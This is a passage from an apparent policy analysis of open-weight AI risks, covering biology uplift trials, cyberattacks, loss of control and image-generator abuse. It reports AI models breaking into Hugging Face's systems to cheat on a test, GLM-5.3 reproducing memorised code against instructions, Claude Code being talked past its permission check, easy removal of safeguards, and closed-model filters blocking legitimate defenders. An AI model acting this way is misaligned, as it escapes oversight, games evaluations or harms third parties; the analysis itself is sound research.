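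The evidence on chemistry is much more limited. Reflection AI used one public set of 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models scored between 58.6 and 78.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The set excludes anything too sensitive to publish, so a high score shows that a model has relevant background knowledge but indicates little about its knowledge of weapons.

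Reflection AI rated Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited", its term for a model that does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. Other models score as well or better on most tests, which supports the rating. But the five best models on the pathogen test were within one percentage point of each other, so each of their developers could make the same claim about its own model, a pattern that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

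Tests that require a model to carry out a task show similar results. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six closed models and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, on three biology tasks done on a computer. All eight beat the median human expert on every task. Open and closed models differed more in how often they refused. On the most sensitive task, three recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused every time, while the two open-weight models hardly ever refused. However, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever refused either, so an attacker would not have needed open weights to get an answer.

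Beam, gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Muse Glimmer each refused more than 60 percent of high-risk biology requests in Reflection AI's tests of 13 models. The other ten refused at most 35.9 percent. These refusals offer little protection against a determined user. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's work on AI and biotechnology, says her team found it cheap and fairly trivial to remove the safeguards from open-weight models. She also says these models' capabilities are quite comparable to those of frontier models.

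CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reached a similar view in 2026, judging GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Their judgement is about what could happen, and it does not distinguish open-weight models from closed ones.

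Knowledge tests also can no longer show whether a new release adds anything once every strong model scores near the maximum. *LABBench2* (2026), a set of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, replaces a 2024 set. The best models had come close to full marks on parts of the older set.

### Novices in the laboratory

If models answer questions better than experts, a novice with a model might be able to do an expert's work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups had the internet, but one also had the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the other had all AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that together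 resemble the work of making a virus.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

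The trial was large for its kind, but it could not rule out a serious effect. Hong and colleagues designed it on the assumption that about 19 percent of participants would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A moderate boost from these models therefore remains possible, though a large one is unlikely.

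The trial used only closed models, but Hong and colleagues had the usual safety filters switched off. This makes the result relevant to open-weight models too, because an attacker with an altered open-weight model faces no filters either. If CAISI is right about GLM-5.2, open-weight models have since overtaken the trial's models in general ability. The result is therefore probably a rough lower limit on how much today's open-weight models could help a novice.

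### Novices at a desk

AI helps much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87 times. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models.

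The models that Zhang and colleagues name are closed, and their safeguards were on, yet 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for research or harm. This lowers the marginal risk of publishing weights, because open-weight models add little if the safeguards on closed models rarely stop anyone.

Planning an entire attack is harder than answering a set of questions. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the company Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either web search or an unnamed model that was not yet on the market. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10 percent of the scale, and appear both in new plans and in revisions of old ones.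 Only the radiological plans met that standard. Experts still rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19 percent of the biological cases and 69 percent of the chemical ones, so good instruction evidently does not always lead to a good plan. This trial is the best evidence here on chemical attacks, but it covers just one model.

Of these trials, only Reflection AI's was designed around open-weight models. Twenty people without a science background had five hours to plan the laboratory production of a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85 percent of that group's total.

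Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. Like the 2023 exercise, the trial had no group with web search alone, but that matters less here because scores could not fall below zero, so most of these participants would have done no worse without a model. The small number of participants is a bigger problem. Suppose that a model would enable 1 novice in 20 to write a workable plan. The chance that a group of ten would include no such person is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A trial of this size will usually miss the rare person who matters most, and Reflection AI cannot tell whether the user who scored 56 was one.

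### From an answer to a weapon

Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path. An attacker must also obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Few people who want to do this have the skill and resources, which is one reason such attacks are rare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will supply the missing skill, according to Transformer.

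The effect of making one step of an attack easier depends on how hard the other steps are. Suppose an attack takes five steps, and a would-be attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting the plan right and a 10 percent chance at each of the other four. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the steps are independent. The chance of success is 0.2 × 0.1⁴, or 1 in 50,000. If a model raises the chance of a good plan to 80 percent, the chance of success becomes 1 in 12,500. The attack is still very unlikely, but the expected harm is four times as great, and a pandemic could kill millions. If the attacker has no chance of succeeding in the laboratory, a better plan adds nothing. The dispute is largely about whether most would-be attackers have a small chance in the laboratory or none.

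The laboratory trial partly supports the more reassuring description. About 95 percent of the novices failed even with a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and models without filters. Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why novices did poorly with models that score highly on tests. First, experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Second, many participants used the models poorly, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements that text describes badly.

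Neither of these obstacles is permanent. People are getting better at using AI, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices. In the laboratory trial, however, half of the participants came from biological fields, and Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience of biology changed how much AI helped with growing cells. But nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques, so AI's effect on people with substantial laboratory training remains untested. Machines may also take over some of the manual work. Liu and colleagues had a closed OpenAI model write the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled harmless DNA correctly in all three attempts. The experiment still required an expensive robot, ordinary supplies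 and a person to pass error messages back to the model.

No study can ethically follow the whole path to a weapon. Benchmarks measure what a model could tell someone who asks the right questions, planning trials measure what a novice can plan on paper, and laboratory trials test whether a novice can carry out part of such a plan. Buying materials without attracting attention, turning an agent into a weapon and deciding to attack remain almost untested. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Trials with novices cannot settle that question, because such programmes employ trained scientists.

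Open weights may mainly add secrecy for an attacker who can already get answers from a closed model. Anthropic has disclosed that people used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could discover this partly because Claude runs on a system it oversees. If the same people had used an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer could not have spotted them.

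## Do open-weight models help cyberattackers more than defenders?

Cyberattackers and the people trying to stop them can do almost all of their work on a computer, whereas someone planning a biological attack eventually has to work in a laboratory. A language model can therefore take over a much larger share of the work on both sides of a cyberattack.

Attackers and defenders both start by finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that someone could misuse. An attacker then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent, and often has to combine several exploits to get from one exposed computer to valuable data. A defender writes a patch to correct the flaw and has to get it onto every machine that runs the software.

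### The same model on both sides

Zhang points out that attackers need only one working exploit, while defenders must guard every way in. A hypothetical company has ten flaws in its systems, any of which would let an attacker in. If the attacker has a 5 percent chance of finding and exploiting each flaw, the chance of a break-in is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If a new open-weight model raises the 5 percent to 20 percent, the chance of a break-in rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

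The company can download the model too. If it finds and repairs seven of the ten flaws, the chance of a break-in is still 49 percent, which is worse than before the release. If it repairs eight, the chance is 36 percent, and the release has made the company slightly safer.

Zhang argues that repairs may be slow because AI tools still make mistakes, so defenders hesitate to use them in the systems that attackers are most likely to target. In early polls, experts also leaned towards the view that AI helps attackers more, at least in the short term. Open weights also let attackers use AI in secret.

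Defenders have a large advantage of their own because repairs last. Once a company has patched a flaw on every machine, no attacker can use it, however good the attacker's model is. The research institute Epoch AI notes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that many defenders can also search for flaws in parallel. With open weights, they can do this privately and adapt the model to their own systems.

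Some defenders also find closed models unreliable for security work. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini), staff of the security company Hacktron complain that some closed models block anything related to security, while others quietly get worse at it. They gave eight models the same tools and had them look for 15 flaws that the makers of a small web application had already patched. The open-weight models trailed the best closed ones slightly.

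Much of this supports giving defenders good AI, which does not always require publishing weights. A closed developer can serve defenders and turn attackers away if it can tell them apart, but in July 2026 Hugging Face found that closed developers' filters could not distinguish between the two.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out a long series of actions) broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets to run commands on one of the company's servers. From there they collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several groups of internal computers.

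Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion. To find out what the agents had done, the security team analysed a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model on its own hardware also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

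When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know who had sent the agents or which model they used. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the intrusion during a test. According to OpenAI, the models had been looking for secret information that would let them cheat.

The case is good evidence that a downloaded model can help a defender when closed models will not. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using them to contain the attack when the two teams first spoke. The case does not show that open weights help attackers less than defenders, because the attacker was a closed-model developer's system.

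Developers of closed models could also prevent such failures by approving investigators in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of building exploits. Advance approval would not help a victim who has not registered, or who does not want to send stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advises defenders to have a tested model ready on their own machines.

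### Recorded misuse

One of the best-documented attackers to use open-weight models is a Chinese hacker with the alias "knaithe". Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes the operation, which was uncovered by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The hacker sent instructions over Telegram to an agent that ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The agent searched for exposed servers, downloaded exploits published by others, and tried them. In one session it found 84 servers running a program with a known flaw, identified only one that might be vulnerable, and failed to break into it.

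None of the agent's attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks worked. Unit 42 still took the agent seriously, because it needed only minutes to choose targets that would have taken a person hundreds of hours to select. DeepSeek also sells access to its models online, so the hacker's use of a DeepSeek model does not prove that the hacker downloaded the weights.

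Closed models also give criminals a lot of help. In late June 2026, a suspected ransomware operator used Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code while breaking into six organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026). Claude ranked one victim's databases by importance and prepared copies for theft. In another intrusion, it refused to continue because nobody had confirmed that the operator had permission, but it complied after the operator opened a new session and claimed to have it. As in the biology trials, weak safeguards on closed models lower the marginal risk of publishing weights.

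Other attackers use strangers' AI models. Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the operators of one attack tool sent it their complete instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the tool looks for AI services anyone can reach, including companies' own model servers, and uses them to plan break-ins. The services' owners pay for the computing, and the attackers stay anonymous and avoid account bans. Because the decoy had no real model behind it, Symantec learned what the tool's operators intended but not how much damage they had done.

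Other reports suggest interest among attackers but are not evidence of attacks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw hackers in Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. According to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026), Google reported in November that state-backed groups and criminals increasingly use generative AI, including multi-agent systems. This growth in general AI use is little evidence of how many of these groups run downloaded models.

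None of these cases shows an open-weight model causing serious damage that a closed one could not have caused. But the known cases are a poor guide to the total. Unit 42 learned about knaithe only because the hacker's agent misconfigured a file server and exposed the whole operation. Security researchers have studied attackers' use of closed models in more detail. For example, *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed prompts that the security company Cisco Talos had recovered from attackers' computers, but only prompts to cloud-based tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. Victims often cannot tell what kind of model attacked them. Hugging Face could not, even with a log of the whole attack.

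### How far open-weight models lag behind

The NTIA advised the US government to track the capability lag, the time defenders have to prepare before open-weight models match closed ones. The usual way to measure it is to take an open-weight model's test score and find the first closed model that scored at least as high:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of that closed model

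Raschka applies this to a fixed index of general benchmarks (HeadTopics, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*). Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, which had a similar score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the next 29 days. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's index of general ability and averaged the lag over several months.

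Epoch AI's separate index for cyber skills combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the latest result, which is for GLM-5.3. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that CAISI tested the same model on its own selection of cyber benchmarks.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how models performed on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web page or breaking a code, and on a set of simulated networks. Attacking one of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far into that network as a closed model from November 2025 and then stalled, which is still well beyond where gpt-oss got in 2025. A real network would be harder to attack because the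 simulated ones have no defenders watching.

| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Kumari, on CAISI's tests of September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's cyber benchmarks | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
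| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmarks | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best models since January | Index of general ability | 4 months |

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was less far behind closed models in hacking than in overall ability. It put the model's cyber skills level with a closed model from February and its overall ability level with one from December. How far a model lags in a particular skill depends largely on what its developer trains it to do. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

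The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only models that anyone can use, whereas CAISI's September comparison and Epoch AI's cyber index include some that were available only to approved users. Counting these tends to lengthen the lag, because developers often give approved users access months before the public.

Public tests probably understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. A public test's questions or material may have been in a model's training data. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, then reviewed the successful runs. In about 80 percent of them, the model had used its memory of the original code, according to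 Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it inflates the scores of both open and closed models, though perhaps not equally.

Limited hardware makes the lag longer for anyone on a small budget. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, which advocates for open models. On the report's general index, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the leader. A lone criminal may be much further behind than the table suggests, unless he can rent or hijack a larger machine.

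### The warning time after Mythos

Anthropic released its closed model Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The model was good at finding vulnerabilities, but its developers worried more about what it could do with them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model could turn vulnerabilities into exploits and combine these into complete attacks.

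At a lag of four months, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview in early August 2026, and at six to seven months, between early October and early November. But these are typical lags, and Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. An open-weight model four months behind the trend would then take eleven months to match it, until March 2027. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills.

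An open-weight model caught up much sooner on one important test. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and published the weights two weeks later. Kumari reports that Anthropic then ran it on ExploitBench, a set of real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in calling GLM-5.3 dangerous, but CAISI also judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at the time.

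GLM-5.3 was probably still behind on longer attacks. Irregular set it 13 scenarios that each require a series of dependent steps, and it completed three of them at least once. Even if it had succeeded in every run of those three, it would have completed only 3/13 of all runs, or 23 percent. Mythos Preview completed 29.2 percent, according to Epoch AI's figures for the same benchmark. (The comparison assumes that both models faced the same scenarios, with equal numbers of runs.)

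Defenders had about five months before a model with part of Mythos Preview's ability became available to everyone, and some used the time well. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's developers credit both better models and better ways of using them in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in all. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported in May was 262 percent above the 2025 average, according to Epoch AI.

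Spending explains some of this increase. Anthropic offered Glasswing partners up to $100 million worth of use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. This suggests that well-maintained software may have few flaws left for a new model to find, which is encouraging for defenders.

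But finding and fixing a flaw protects only the people who install the patch, and the patch can increase the danger for everyone else. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then build an exploit for it. This used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from eight of them without human help. By October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Those fixes were public, but users had not yet received them as updates.

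Attackers can use an open-weight model to exploit flaws that defenders fixed during the warning time before the model's release, on machines that haven't yet received the fixes. Browser makers can reduce this risk by updating users' machines sooner after publishing a fix. A factory or hospital can't do this for equipment that nobody updates, and more warning time would not help it much unless it replaced the equipment.

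*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten essay of August 2026, treats the threat from criminals as less urgent. It expects that AI-assisted hacking might do billions of dollars of damage, but that governments would then quickly ban open-weight models, so there is little point in putting political effort into a ban beforehand. The weakness of this argument is that a ban can stop future releases but cannot recall the weights used in the attacks.

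### Loss of control

The same essay takes a different view of AI systems that escape human control and act against people's interests. It argues that people have to prepare in advance, because a very intelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready to act. Published weights would seem especially dangerous in this case because nobody can recall them.

Astral Codex Ten nevertheless argues that the added danger is limited. The best closed models have been about six months ahead of open-weight models for several years. If the closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably act as people intend, they have six months to warn people, help them prepare and plan a defence before an unaligned open-weight model of the same ability appears. They also remain stronger afterwards.

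The argument fails if the closed models are not aligned either, and the essay admits that nobody knows how to align AI. The intrusion into Hugging Face the month before is a small example of the problem. Closed models broke into another company's systems to do better on a test, and their developer noticed only six days after the break-in ended. An open-weight model then helped investigate the attack, whereas the essay predicts that closed models will protect people from open-weight ones.

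The argument could also fail if a closed model hides what it can do, because developers can use the six months to prepare only if they recognise the danger. With GLM-5.3, testers could at least see the misbehaviour. Irregular forbade it to reproduce code from memory, and its output showed that it repeatedly did so anyway.

Most people who download a model today can use it but cannot make it stronger than the best closed models. Closed models might lose their lead if open-weight models become good enough at AI research to improve themselves, because a rogue copy would no longer have to stay six months behind. The world would then be closer to one in which every holder of a model could be "their own frontier lab", which the essay describes as scarier than the present one.

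For now, such a copy would also need a lot of hardware. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, which would be hard to take over unnoticed. Smaller models need less hardware, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

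## What harm have open image and voice generators done?

Sexual imagery is the best-documented harm from published weights. The victims are children, and adults whose likeness someone used without their consent. Investigators have found thousands of images, recognised some of the victims, and uncovered collections of altered models that offenders built from published weights. The evidence on biological weapons, by contrast, comes mostly from tests, and the evidence on cyberattacks comes from a few operations that researchers happened to discover.

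### Why local, alterable models matter

People faked sexual images long before 2022, first with photo editors and later with small AI programs such as DeepFaceLab and DeepNude, which Ding et al. (2026) describe as forerunners of today's generators. Each AI program did one narrow job, such as putting one person's face on another's body. Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, could produce a photorealistic picture of almost any scene from a written description.

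Closed image generators can do this too, but their providers can block requests, which they can't do when a model runs on the user's own computer. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse to undress a person in a photo.

Most users who fine-tune an image model to depict a particular person do it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of numbers to add to them:

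new weights = W + B × A

Suppose W is a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, or one million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, together they hold only 16,000 numbers. The user can save these in a small file, called an adapter, and share it with anyone who has the same base model. An adapter is useless without the base model's weights, so this sharing depends on developers publishing them.

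### Images of children

Stanford Internet Observatory's 2023 study *Generative ML and CSAM*, which completed all six of Kapoor and colleagues' steps, found that computer-generated images were a tiny part of the abuse material on the forums it covered. They remain a small part of the total but have become far more realistic. The best series of counts comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to view and assess such material. The 2025 figures below, and the 2024 figures for reports and videos, are from its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The other 2024 figures come from subtracting the 2025 total from the charity's two-year total of 15,036.

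| Realistic AI-generated abuse material | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing it | 193 | 491 |
| Images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 |
| Still images only | about 7,000 | 4,586 |

The number of videos rose more than 260-fold, but the total rose by only about 15 percent, and the number of still images fell by about a third. The IWF's analysts think offenders may have moved from images to video after developers released several open video models in 2025. The counts depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports to them, so they are a poor measure of how much material exists. Much of it never reaches the IWF because offenders keep it on their own devices or share it over encrypted networks.

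Synthetic images of child sexual abuse can have real victims, though some people argue that they have none. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes offenders who trained adapters on pictures of known victims, including a woman now in her twenties whose abuser photographed her between the ages of three and eight. Offenders can now make new images of her abuse indefinitely. According to the report, there is also no evidence for the argument that synthetic images could keep offenders away from real abuse.

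The same report has the clearest evidence on open-weight models. In December 2025, analysts examined one dark web forum and found 202 altered models, some of which reproduced the likeness of identified victims or child actors. The IWF calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. On some forums, offenders warn each other that online services could identify them, and some forums ban members who use such services to make it. This is unusually direct evidence of marginal risk, because the offenders themselves explain why a closed model would not serve them as well.

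### Images of adults

Adapters that depict adults are much easier to find. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, identified almost 35,000 downloadable models for depicting real people on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined more than 40 million images and 230,000 models on Civitai and found a disproportionate rise in sexual and other adult content. These figures don't measure the number of victims, because one adapter may produce no sexual images or thousands, and much adult content depicts nobody real.

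A test of Hugging Face gives a better idea of what people want from such tools. The site hosts Spaces, small web apps that let visitors try a model in their browser. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) asked nine of the most prominent image-editing models to undress a woman in an AI-generated photo, and seven complied. They then set up their own image-editing Spaces, without advertising them for sexual use. Over a week, they logged 1,081 different requests and returned an error message to each. They classified 73 percent as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent (about 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in a photo, and 6.7 percent (about 50) concerned a minor.

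Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 percent a lower limit, because other Spaces are openly advertised for sexual uses. But the figure may be too high for image editing as a whole, because people with ordinary requests can use Gemini or ChatGPT, while those whom these services refuse have to look elsewhere. An AI model also did the classifying, with only some of its answers checked by hand, and nobody knows how many of the photos showed real people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about image editing in general, but it supports the view that open-weight models attract people whom closed services turn away.

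Closed services do not always refuse such requests. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok used it to undress people in photos on a huge scale. Eunews cites an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced 3 million sexual images, including about 20,000 of children. That estimate of total output can't be compared with the IWF's count of files that its analysts found and judged illegal, so it does not show that Grok is a larger source than open-weight models. But a closed model is a safer baseline only if its provider maintains the safeguards, although xAI could at least change Grok for every user at once.

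No source gives the share of sexual deepfakes that come from open-weight models. Image files sometimes contain the names of the model and adapter used, but people can remove them. Operators of "nudification" apps, which alter photos to make people appear nude, seldom reveal which model they run. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated images online at the time. For many others, the search found only an old search result or a page that named the politician and linked to a nudification tool. Even for the eight, the search could not show what software made the images.

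The altered models are therefore firm evidence that open weights contribute to the harm. The image counts measure the scale of the harm but don't separate images made with open models from those made with closed ones. Offenders say they prefer open models for making abuse imagery of children, so open models probably account for a large share of it. Any estimate of their share of imagery of adults is much less certain because of Grok and the apps.

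### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5's developers trained it on images from LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned pictures from the web. In December 2023, after the model had been published, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known child abuse images in that collection.

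Deleting those images from the collection could not change a model that had already learned from them. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford researchers urged anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, but that could help only with future models. Even clean data would not have fully solved the problem, because a model that has learned separately about children and about sexual activity can combine the two. Google was able to withhold its own generator, Imagen. It trained Imagen on another LAION collection, found pornography and racist slurs in an audit of the data, and decided in 2022 not to release the model.

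Stable Diffusion came with a program that checks finished pictures for sexual content, but it is separate from the weights, so anyone running the model on their own computer can leave it out. The remaining option was to withdraw the model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was eventually withdrawn but still circulates widely. Its roughly one billion parameters take up about two gigabytes, so copies are easy to keep and share, and the adapters people made for it still work.

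The withdrawal may still have helped a little, by making the model harder for newcomers to find and discouraging companies from building on it. Its effect must have shrunk as developers published better image models. The model is far below the threshold of 10 billion parameters in Executive Order 14110. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* acknowledges that this threshold leaves many capable open models outside its scope, and that size may be a poor guide to what an image generator can do. The best-documented harm from open weights comes largely from models that the US inquiry did not formally cover.

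### Cloned voices, fraud and disinformation

The added risk from open weights is less clear for cloned voices, fraud and disinformation, mainly because closed services are harder to police in these areas. A filter can detect a nude picture whatever the user's purpose, but it cannot detect fraud as easily, because a sentence such as "I've lost my phone, please call me on this number" is harmless in most conversations. A voice service can ask for proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning, though it will often have to take the customer's word for it.

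A well-known case of election deception involved a closed service. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice, made with the online service ElevenLabs, told them not to vote in the state's primary. An open-weight voice model would have given the caller more privacy, since ElevenLabs could suspend the account, but the caller did not need one to produce a convincing voice.

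Older methods are also better substitutes for AI in fraud and propaganda than in sexual imagery. A fraudster can pose as a grandchild on a bad phone line without AI, and a propagandist can put a false caption on a real photo. Both must still get past other people's defences, such as a bank delaying a suspicious payment or a social network removing fake accounts. Kapoor and colleagues argued that when a model makes propaganda easier to write, spreading it remains as hard as before. A sexual image, by contrast, can harm its victim as soon as a few classmates or colleagues see it.

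Open-weight voice and text models could still be useful to criminals who target many people, because they pay no fee per message and no provider can notice a pattern and cut them off. It is hard to measure how much open weights contribute to fraud losses, because a victim of a cloned voice often has no recording to examine, and even a recording may not identify the model.

### What can be done after publication

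Websites that share models cannot recall downloaded files, but they can make harmful versions harder to find. In May 2025, Civitai promised to remove all deepfakes of identifiable people, which the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) welcomed. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent, yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models there explicitly designed to make pornography of female celebrities.

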